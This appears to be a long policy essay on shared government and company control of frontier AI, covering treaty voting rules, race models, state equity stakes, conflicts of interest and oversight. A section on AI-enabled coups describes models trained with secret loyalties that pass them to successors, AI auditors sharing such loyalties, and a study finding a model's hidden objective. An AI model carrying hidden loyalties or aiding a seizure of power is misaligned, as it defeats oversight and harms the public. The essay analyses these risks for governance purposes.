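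MacAskill calls his preference for an international project tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. His main worries are poor decisions, bureaucracy and too much power in one organisation. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements replacing it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If superintelligence followed AGI within a year or two, the interim rules, with their American majority, might govern the whole transition.

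### A disputed training run

Suppose engineers want to start a training run that could produce a model able to do AI research by itself. Safety tests on the previous model gave ambiguous results. The US government wants to start at once, while Britain, Japan and the Netherlands want three more months of testing.

In Bostrom's design, AGI Corp's board decides whether to start a training run. The three allies may own shares, but shareholders do not normally vote on training runs, and the run might be over before they could replace any directors. If the board shares the allies' doubts, it can wait even if the US government wants to proceed, because the government would have given up its options to commandeer the company. If the board agrees with the government and starts the run, the allies can do little except keep the finished product out of their own markets.

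In Belfield's partnership, the US government would listen to the objections and then decide for itself. The allies could withdraw, but the chips for this run would already be in an American data centre, because the partnership would have ordered them a generation in advance. Their withdrawal would do more damage to the next cluster. The companies would have no formal vote either, although the government would struggle to carry out the run without their engineers.

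Starting a training run is not on the treaty project's list of major decisions, even though the project looks more restrictive. The list includes the choice of developer, limits on the values that the AI learns, deployment, and the release of weights. The United States could therefore start a run with its 52 percent of the vote, unless the project's safety policy forbade it. Members would have to approve that policy by a two-thirds majority, so the allies could try to add a rule against starting the next run when test results are ambiguous.

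The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to prevent the United States from taking over the project. MacAskill does not specify how many countries would have to act together. New Zealand could halt the development of superintelligence alone if one country were enough, but Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would need three more countries to join them if the threshold were six.

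Deployment needs the larger majority, but the draft treaty does not define "deployment". If the term excludes use inside the project, the American majority could also decide to use the new model to develop its successor, at least where the founders had already unlocked the weights. The allies would then vote only on what outsiders could use.

Both gaps would close if the list of major decisions also included the start of any training run above a set size and the first use of its model for AI research. Under the six-of-nine rule, any four founders could then block either step. Like the holder of a golden share, they could also use that power to win unrelated concessions. Intelsat's 60-day rule could limit such bargaining by letting a smaller majority approve the run if members were still divided after 60 days. That rule suited satellite launches, where members mostly risked money, but it would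 let a run that might produce superintelligence go ahead after two months even if the safety tests were still ambiguous.

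## How joint control changes the race

Whoever builds superintelligence first may gain an enormous advantage, so every developer has a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. Two races create this pressure. American companies compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, while the United States competes with China for military and economic power. An arrangement that slows one race can speed up the other. If the American labs merged, they would stop competing with each other, but the Chinese government might see the merger as the start of a weapons programme.

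*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes much the same exchange of one race for another. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They list corporate racing as a drawback of light regulation and an arms race as a drawback of a US national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. In their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, but raises the risk of war from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgements, and they consider both courses unacceptable. Joint control falls between the two, so its effect depends on how much of each race it keeps.

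### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model, in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

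A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with enmity 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. A team that drops every precaution adds at most 1 to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that seldom changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, the team without precautions always beats a fully careful rival.

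The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to the team, because the project succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The gain is therefore εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

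s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2.

The answer changes when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everybody knows everything, the second-best team limits how careful the leader can be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also what it could expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore stays out of the contest as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

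s = Δ/e

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.8 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 38% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 63% | 83% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 59% | 83% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for skill always reduce the risk in this model. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the best of five teams is unlikely to be a weak one that gambles.

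The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to take risks. This matters for joint control because a state partner may see inside several labs. An agency that tests every lab's models could warn them all about a new danger without telling each one how far ahead its competitors are. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that complete secrecy interferes with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

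### When a rival owns shares

Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, hopes that selling shares in an American AGI company to foreigners would make rival powers slightly less willing to race. He doesn't calculate the effect, but the model can roughly illustrate it. Suppose a rival cares only about money and owns a share k of the leading company. If the leader succeeds, the rival gets k instead of nothing, so its enmity is 1 − k. A 20 percent share, the maximum Bostrom suggests for any one country, gives an enmity of 0.8.

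Suppose also that both sides know their capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.4. Without the shareholding, the leader's safety can be at most 0.4/1 = 0.4, because the rival would try to overtake a more careful leader. With the shareholding, it can be as high as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent. The rival could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.1, for an expected gain of 0.1. Staying behind is worth the same, because the rival would own 20 percent of a project with a 50 percent chance of success.

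A government that owns part of every domestic developer could affect the race at home in the same way. Suppose it owns a share k of each of two companies, and their managers weigh the owners' interests by the size of their holdings. A competitor's success is then worth k to a company's owners taken together, because the government profits from it. Enmity is again 1 − k. If neither company knows any capabilities and µ = 1, the safety each chooses is:

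| Government's share of each company | Enmity | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5%, as Altman suggested | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 50%, as in the Sanders bill | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The last row probably overstates the effect of half-ownership, but the comparison is useful. A 5 percent stake changes almost nothing even if managers consider the shareholder's other investments, and they have little reason to do so for a passive shareholder. The large effect comes from an owner that makes competitors stop competing, and American Action Forum feared the Sanders bill would create such an owner.

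Fear for national security can offset the effect of shares on enmity. A government may expect the winner to disable its weapons or overthrow it, a loss that dividends cannot replace. If that loss is worth f on the model's scale, the government's enmity is 1 − k + f. A loss of 0.2 cancels the benefit of a 20 percent holding. With the same holding, a loss of 0.5 raises enmity to 1.3, so the government would prefer a disaster to the leader's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention such cases but leave them out of their analysis.

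The rival may also doubt that it will keep its shares. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the host government will seize them, a holding of 20 percent has the same effect as a secure holding of 10 percent. Enmity is then 0.9, and competition limits the leader in the example to a safety of 0.44.

Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks China might pursue its own project even if it had invested heavily in an American company and trusted Washington to respect its property, because its government could still fear that the United States would refuse to sell it the best AI. He argues that rivals would have even stronger reasons to race against a national project or a closely held private company, which would offer them no share of the profits or votes. He also thinks that if a race clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, a rival might slow down and rely on the company it partly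 owned, though most of the restraint would then come from the fear of catastrophe.

### A part-state company among private competitors

In economists' model of a mixed duopoly, a private company competes with one that the state partly owns. The private company maximises profit, while the part-state company weighs profit against public welfare. *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly* (Matsumura, 1998) finds that when each company chooses how much to produce, partial state ownership can be better for society than either full state ownership or none.

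In an example with invented numbers, the price is 100 minus total output, and a company that makes q units has costs of q²/2, so each further unit costs it about q. Welfare is what the goods are worth to buyers minus the cost of making them.

| Weight the part-state company gives to welfare | Its output | Private company's output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (profit only) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 3,125 |
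| 0.8 | 35.7 | 21.4 | 42.9 | 3,214 |
| 1 (welfare only) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 3,200 |

Two profit-seeking companies produce too little, because scarcity keeps the price high. A state company that cares only about welfare produces until making another unit would cost 40, the market price. That takes sales from the private company, which could have made another unit for about 20. If the state company produces a little less, a larger share of production goes to the cheaper producer. The best weight on welfare in this example is 0.8, although the gain over a weight of 1 is less than half a percent. Economists have since found versions of the model in which full state ownership or full private ownership does best.

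Most of this does not apply to superintelligence. In Matsumura's market, both companies sell their goods, and buyers benefit when either produces more. In a race, one company may take nearly the whole prize, and extra effort can mean less time for safety. A state company that tried to serve the public by producing more would be racing harder. The model also leaves out disasters that harm people who never bought the product.

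A closer comparison is a research race in which the winner takes everything. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) shows that private competitors invest too much in such a race because they duplicate each other's work. If one of two companies is state-owned, both invest less, and society is better off even though the innovation arrives later. The paper considers wasted money but not danger, and it assumes that neither company learns from the other's research. AI developers learn much from each other through published papers and staff who change employers.

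The race model gives a similar result for safety if one of the two teams is public-spirited. Suppose that neither team knows any capabilities, µ = 1, and the public team has enmity 0 while the private one has enmity 1. The public team takes every precaution. A private team with safety s then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so it chooses the s that maximises s(1 − s²/2), about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The private team becomes safer too, because its opponent no longer skips precautions to win.

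However, the private team wins two thirds of the time, so a state that shares control of only the careful company would usually have no control over the winning AI. The result also requires a public partner that doesn't mind which team succeeds, but a government that wants its own company to win, or to beat China, brings its enmity into the partnership.

### Merging the developers

Several of the proposals in earlier sections would combine the Western developers into one project. The main argument for this is that a project with a long lead could spend longer testing its systems without fear that a competitor would overtake it. Belfield expects an allied partnership to have a clear lead because its members make nearly all the most advanced chips and have more of the leading researchers. He also argues that private companies must satisfy shareholders, attract customers and avoid running out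 of money, and that they don't bear all the harm from an accident.

MacAskill makes the same argument for the treaty project in his Forethought paper. The project's unusually large training runs are meant to put it decisively ahead. He knows this would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in return for the ability to stop and start development. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be extremely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself.

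How much time a merger gains depends on who else is in the race. Suppose an American lab is one month ahead of its closest domestic competitor and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer, which was jhallard's estimate for early 2026. The lab can pause for about a month before another company overtakes it, while a merged American project could pause for about seven. If the merger leads China to pool its own chips and engineers, and the gap shrinks to three months, the merged project can still pause for longer than the single lab could. But if bureaucracy and resignations then delay the project by four months, it falls behind China.

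Davidson and Hadshar make the main case against a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but think the benefit may be small. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government can regulate several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers with a safer product if customers can tell that it is safer.

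They find it unclear whether joint control would increase or reduce the American lead over China. Pooling computing power would speed up the American project, but less innovation and more bureaucracy could slow it down. Even a larger lead might not produce a pause. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to explain why it had stopped.

Forethought is very uncertain but guesses that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its other reasons are that a merger would probably intensify the race with China and that governments could feasibly regulate competition at home. The case for merging would be much stronger if China lacked the chips to respond or if domestic regulation failed.

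Some measures against concentrated power would make it harder to pause development. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a government could require the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. Effective computing is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The rule would prevent one company from getting far ahead, but it would also leave that company less time to stop and test. Belfield wants a long lead because it allows caution, while Davidson and Hadshar fear that a project could misuse it.

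A government could also slow the domestic race without a merger. Forethought suggests that several companies could stay in business but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models. The companies would still compete for customers, but none could gain an advantage by starting a dangerous training run early. This would restrain only the companies under the body's authority, so its members would still worry about China.

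### How China might respond

According to Belfield, a government that expects to lose the race has three choices: accept the winner's dominance, negotiate an agreement, or threaten to interfere. Interference could mean espionage, cyberattacks, sanctions, a blockade or even strikes on data centres. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as a possible response to an American merger. Forethought also expects China to try harder to steal the weights of a single project, which would be more valuable but harder to steal.

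Belfield thinks allies would make the American project less frightening. The US president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if several governments and companies had to know about it. The partners would also need to tell each other when a training run was due and what the risk assessments had found, and they could send China an edited version of this information. This is a sensible argument about surprise attacks, but a joint project would do less to calm a Chinese government that fears falling permanently behind, since a stronger coalition makes that more likely.

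China can already steer its labs without owning them, so it need not copy an American merger. The Cairo Review lists conditions that could lead Beijing to harsher measures, including evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold. Those measures would probably start with tighter licensing and closer official supervision. If they drove researchers away, China would have more reason to fear losing the race, and its labs would be no faster.

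Joint control can provoke this response even when its purpose is safety. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington would not let a company's values limit national power. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as already nationalized, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. Each government can therefore interpret the other's oversight of its companies as preparation to use AI as a weapon.

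Some kinds of joint control look more threatening to rival countries than others. An American agency that can only block dangerous releases gives China less to fear than a defence ministry that directs the training. But outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of control a government has if the work is classified, and the US government's tests of frontier models are partly classified. The Cairo Review recommends talks on a short list of subjects, such as dangerous capabilities, notice of high-risk releases, and incidents. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. A channel for reporting accidents could prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit which models either country trains.

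### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several American developers asked for a slower pace and the president refused, although many people expect companies to hurry and governments to restrain them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate on it, in addition to his plan for outside evaluators inside the labs. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

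Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Clayton, his choice to lead the Super Intelligence Force, has also stressed the risk of not being first.

The companies' statements are weaker evidence than they seem. A leading company gains from a general slowdown if it keeps its position, and it risks little by calling for caution while nobody has agreed to act on it. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training is better evidence, because a competitor could use that time to catch up. The executives' request for coordination also fits the race model, in which each team may prefer that all teams be more careful but lose if it is the only careful one.

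A willing government could help companies that want relief from racing each other. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law, and they have no good way to check that everyone is complying. A government could make the agreement lawful, inspect the data centres and apply the same limits to a company that refused to join. Trump declined because of the race with other countries, and his government thus passed that pressure on to the companies that were asking for relief.

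The effect of a government partner depends on its powers. Suppose a company wants to delay a training run by three months and the government wants no delay. If the run needs the consent of both, it waits three months, because the more cautious side can block it. If the government can order the run to start, because it controls a majority of the board or owns the facility, the run starts immediately. When the government is the more cautious partner, a veto is enough to slow the company down.

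A golden share or a power over releases is fairly safe in the hands of a government that wants to win the race, since the worst it can do directly with either is fail to slow development. Majority ownership and the power to direct a contractor let the same government order faster development. The government can also speed up the race without formal control by giving contracts, chips and electricity to whichever developer moves fastest. A company that insisted on a slower training schedule could lose its government business to a rival, much as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

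## Who oversees a company that the state partly controls

When a company and a state share control of a powerful AI, each has a reason to watch the other. The company can refuse an unlawful order from a president, and officials can stop an executive who tries to use the AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) therefore recommends contracts that let both the developer and the government veto especially dangerous projects.

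The opposite view is that the government and the company stop watching each other once they profit from the same product. On this view, the government protects the company from rivals and lawsuits, the company does what the government wants, and nobody outside is strong enough to object. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has warned of such a "corporate-government fusion", and the R Street Institute quotes his remark with approval.

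Both views can be right about the same company. A developer might refuse to build autonomous weapons and still welcome a government rule that keeps new competitors out.

### How the conflict of interest arises

Suppose the US government owns 5 percent of a developer worth $1.25 trillion, which was OpenAI's valuation in November 2026. Government testers find that the next model can help design a dangerous virus, and adding better safeguards would delay its release by three months. If the delay cuts the company's value by 8 percent, the government's stake loses $5 billion in value.

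This loss is small compared with the cost of a pandemic, so a government that weighed both would order the delay. But the loss appears at once and somebody has to explain it, whereas the pandemic may never happen. If the shares also fund children's accounts or yearly cheques, voters lose money too. Officials then have a reason to accept a weaker test or a shorter delay.

A government that owns part of only one developer can favour it with contracts, a quick review or an export licence, and can delay a rival's model on safety grounds that the rival cannot easily disprove. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, speaking to CBS News, compared a government in this position to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

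The Commerce Department, which tests frontier models and ordered Anthropic's off the market in June, also bought the government's stake in Intel. CTV News reported that Sam Altman discussed a government stake in OpenAI with officials including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. No evidence has emerged that the talks influenced any decision about a model, but an outsider would find such influence hard to rule out.

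Testing unreleased models also gives the government information that other investors lack. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a listed company's model, a state fund that sold its shares in the company before the flaw became public would be trading on inside information. CBS News reports that Trump said in November he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about insider-trading charges.

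The Substack writer scenarica argues in *The Shareholder's Brake* that the conflict is worse in AI than elsewhere. Regulators and shareholders both want a bank to stay solvent, but a regulator of frontier AI must sometimes hold back a profitable model, which destroys some of the value of the state's own stake. This overstates the contrast, since bank regulators also make banks keep more capital than their shareholders would like. Still, a bank can usually keep doing business while it raises capital, whereas a developer earns nothing from a model it is not allowed to release.

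Doug Farrar, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, sees the conflict as an opportunity. He called the government's stakes in the AI supply chain a "point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry seriously. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* reports his remark with alarm. A president who wanted less regulation, or chatbots friendlier to the administration, would have the same leverage.

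### R Street's objections and the replies

R Street rejects outright ownership, small equity stakes and profit-sharing. It argues on economic grounds that when a state owns part of an industry, its officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials, and newcomers would suffer most because they know the procedures least. R Street also thinks the United States leads in technology because its firms compete freely, and that the country would lose this advantage over China under state direction.

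As evidence, it uses OECD reports on state-owned enterprises, which describe political interference, patronage and confused responsibility. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

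The other main objection, raised by R Street, is that a government with a stake in an AI company would press it to change what its models tell people. R Street points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over a comedian's jokes about Trump. It reasons that if the golden share in U.S. Steel can keep a plant in Illinois running, a stake in an AI company could influence that company's content.

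The Civil Aeronautics Board owned no airlines, however, and Carr holds no shares in broadcasters. These examples show that ordinary regulators can also protect an industry or bully it, which complicates R Street's recommendation of general taxes and regulation instead of stakes. Ownership does make informal pressure easier, though. A broadcaster can fight the loss of its licence in public proceedings, but a company that gets a call from a large shareholder has much less to challenge.

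Sacks raised similar objections from the Republican side and called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

The usual reply is Kalash's design, in which a separate fund holds shares with few or no votes. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, written for large investors, objects that such a holder "still has the regulator's phone". Without votes, the state can't give orders as a shareholder, but it still gains when the company grows, and the president still chooses many of the people who regulate the company.

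An intermediary may achieve little by itself. In Canada, a state corporation negotiated the Cohere investment, but the industry minister had already promised to make the company "a Canadian champion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*. A rival Canadian developer would hardly expect the same government to be neutral. It would probably help more to let an agency with no interest in the industry's growth decide whether to restrain a developer, as the United States tried to do with nuclear power.

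### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear weapons programme in 1947. In 1954 Congress also gave it the job of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from the dangers of those stations. The commission helped pay for early reactors and then decided whether they were safe enough to run. In 1957 Congress capped liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would cover $500 million of that.

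A study for the commission that year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. Researchers updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and found that an accident could kill as many as 45,000. The commission did not publish those findings and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from a Freedom of Information Act request. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether the emergency cooling systems it had approved would work.

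Congress was slow to act partly because it had left the subject to one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose leading members were enthusiastic about nuclear power. In October 1974, Congress passed a law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. That agency later became part of the Department of Energy.

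Much of the old regulatory staff moved to the new commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Critics have since complained, conversely, that a pure safety regulator has no reason to care whether anyone can afford to build a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the commission to state in its mission that it should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

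CAISI is in a similar position to the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff before 1975, because it tests models for the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote American business. Moving CAISI out of the department would be a modest reform that doesn't depend on whether the state owns any shares.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, so that the banks can lend again. Fannie Mae began as a government agency in 1938 and became a shareholder-owned company after a 1968 law. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970. Before their rescue, the president appointed five of the 18 directors at each, and the Treasury could lend each of them $2.25 billion. Their bonds carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would never let the companies fail and lent to them at low interest rates.

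The law required them to hold capital of only 2.5 percent against the loans on their own books. Suppose such a company owns $100 of mortgages, financed with $2.50 from shareholders and $97.50 of debt. If the mortgages gain $5, the shareholders get all of it, but if the mortgages lose $5, the shareholders lose only $2.50 and somebody else has to cover the rest. A company in this position has a strong reason to grow and take risks.

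Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were supervised by a small, weak office whose budget Congress controlled. The two companies reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, and politicians of both parties liked the cheap mortgages they supported. Congress created a stronger regulator in July 2008, when house prices were already collapsing, and on 6 September that regulator took control of both companies. The Treasury eventually paid in about $190 billion and received rights to buy 79.9 percent of each company. It later collected more in dividends than it had paid in.

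Kalash wants any state stake in an AI company to come with a promise that the state will not rescue the company. Fannie Mae's bonds carried much the same warning, but lenders ignored it because they expected the government to step in during a crisis. They would probably expect the same for a developer that ran the army's AI, and the resulting cheap credit would help it train larger models than its competitors. Kalash also proposes keeping safety documents and essential infrastructure in escrow, where an outside party would hold them and release them if the company failed. This might make the promise more believable, because the state could keep the service running while letting shareholders lose their money.

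The rescue also shows how shared control can limit the courts. In 2012 the Treasury and the regulator agreed that nearly all the companies' profits would go to the Treasury. Private shareholders sued, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2008 law barred judges from interfering with the regulator's decision, because it had acted within its powers as the companies' temporary manager. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of contract.

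### AI-enabled coups

Overseers mostly worry about favouritism and hidden losses, but an AI far more capable than any human could also help its controllers take over the state. Davidson and colleagues call this an AI-enabled coup and think one person might be able to carry it out. An ordinary coup depends on people who can refuse an order or warn someone. Even the one that deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 took about 60 soldiers. AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and engineers a plotter now needs.

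One danger is AI that openly obeys a few leaders. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first if they conflict. Another danger is a secret loyalty, which an executive could have AI researchers build into a developer's next model. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, perhaps until the armed forces were using a model that had it. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

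The remaining danger is that only a few people have access to AI much better than everyone else's. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI takes over all AI research. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead could be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic.

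Joint control changes each danger differently for executives and heads of state.

| Danger | A company executive as plotter | A head of state as plotter |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys leaders | Officials can inspect the AI's instructions and object | The company can refuse to train it, unless the state can compel or replace the company |
| Secret loyalties | Government auditors can search the training data, but the AI may reach the armed forces sooner | Officials who work inside the developer may be able to insert a loyalty |
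| Exclusive access | The state has the same model | The president's officials may get the model before Congress, the courts or the opposition |

A company's refusal protects against a head of state only if no competitor steps in. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI stepped in. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to obey the law and that government contracts include this rule, so that the protection doesn't depend on an executive having the courage to refuse.

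Davidson and colleagues also want the armed forces to buy AI from several developers, whose systems could then monitor each other. This would be impossible if the developers merged into a single project. If that project were far ahead, no outsider would understand its methods well enough to audit it, and its own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. They therefore advise against a merger unless other risks require it, and if one goes ahead, they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization.

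Early access for the state also carries a risk, because the agencies that get it answer to the president. The 30 days of government access in Trump's June 2026 order would be worth about nine months of progress at the average pace Davidson estimates. Davidson and colleagues would give the same access to members of Congress from all major parties, to auditors and to many of the developer's employees, with close monitoring for dangerous uses.

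To illustrate when sharing control helps, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the chief executive would try to seize power and, independently, a 5 percent chance that the president would.

| Arrangement | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|
| One of them controls the AI alone | 5% |
| The AI needs both, and neither can persuade the other | 0.25% |
| The AI needs both, and a plotter has a 40% chance of persuading the other | About 4% |
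| Each has a separate working copy | 9.75% |

Sharing control reduces the risk by a factor of 20 if it requires the consent of two people who stay independent of each other. It hardly helps if the two are close allies, and it nearly doubles the risk if each side simply receives the model weights.

### What outsiders can reach

Courts, legislators, auditors, whistleblowers and journalists have different powers over companies than over government agencies. A company that the state partly controls often doesn't fit fully into either category. The table describes American law.

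| | Private company | State agency | Mixed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Victims can sue it, but the Constitution does not bind it | The Constitution binds it, but victims can rarely sue over its policy choices | Victims can sue, but it may plead that the state approved its design |
| Congress | Can demand documents and testimony | Can also cut its budget | Can demand documents, though each partner may refer questions to the other |
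| Auditors | Outside auditors by agreement, as under the White House accord | Inspectors general and Congress's audit office | Government auditors for public money, others by agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Protection depends on the subject and the state | Federal law protects most staff outside intelligence | Federal law protects most contractors' staff outside intelligence |
| Press and public | No general right to documents | Can request documents that are not secret | No right to the company's own files unless the state controls it |

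The defence in the first row comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The court ruled that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of the dangers it knew about. An AI developer that built a model to a government specification could try the same argument. Joint control might then remove the threat of lawsuits, which is one of a private company's main reasons to be careful.

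Congress has the broadest powers but has often learned of the new stakes after the government announced them. DeHaven told CBS News that the administration built its portfolio without legislation, whereas Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and DeHaven expects them to examine the stakes in 2027. Some Democrats asked for documents on several mining investments earlier in 2026.

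Federal whistleblower law protects a contractor's employee who reports "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, an engineer worried about an AI may be unable to show that the danger is specific, because experts disagree about what advanced systems will do. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely.

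### Secrecy

A state partner can classify information. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. That excludes most of a private developer's own research. Once the developer works for the state or shares a project with it, officials can classify much more. Classification also raises the risk for an employee who leaks, from dismissal and a lawsuit for a company secret to prison for classified defence information.

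The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies and government-controlled corporations. It does not cover a private body just because that body receives public funding. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused a request for the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study, because private researchers held the data and no agency had obtained them. Even when an agency has the documents, it can withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets, and a test report on a jointly controlled model could easily qualify as both.

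Secrecy can also end a lawsuit. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three engineers who had died in a bomber crash. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and few, if any, real secrets. The government can use this power, called the state secrets privilege, to protect companies too. Five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit because it might have exposed state secrets.

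Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full description of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But it is safer to let more kinds of people see the secrets. For example, judges and congressional staff with clearances could read the test reports, and an official who classified a report would have to justify the decision to someone outside the project.

### When a company counts as the state

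The US Constitution limits what the government may do to people, but it mostly leaves private companies free to ban users for their opinions. A government could try to avoid those limits by acting through a company. The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), which concerned Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress created in 1970.

The artist Michael Lebron had arranged to display a political work on a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station, and Amtrak refused to show it. The law that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not settle the constitutional question with that label. A corporation counts as part of the government for the purposes of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, if the government

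- created it by a special law
- did so to pursue governmental aims
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions, but Lebron still lost because an appeals court later found that Amtrak could lawfully keep political advertising off that billboard.

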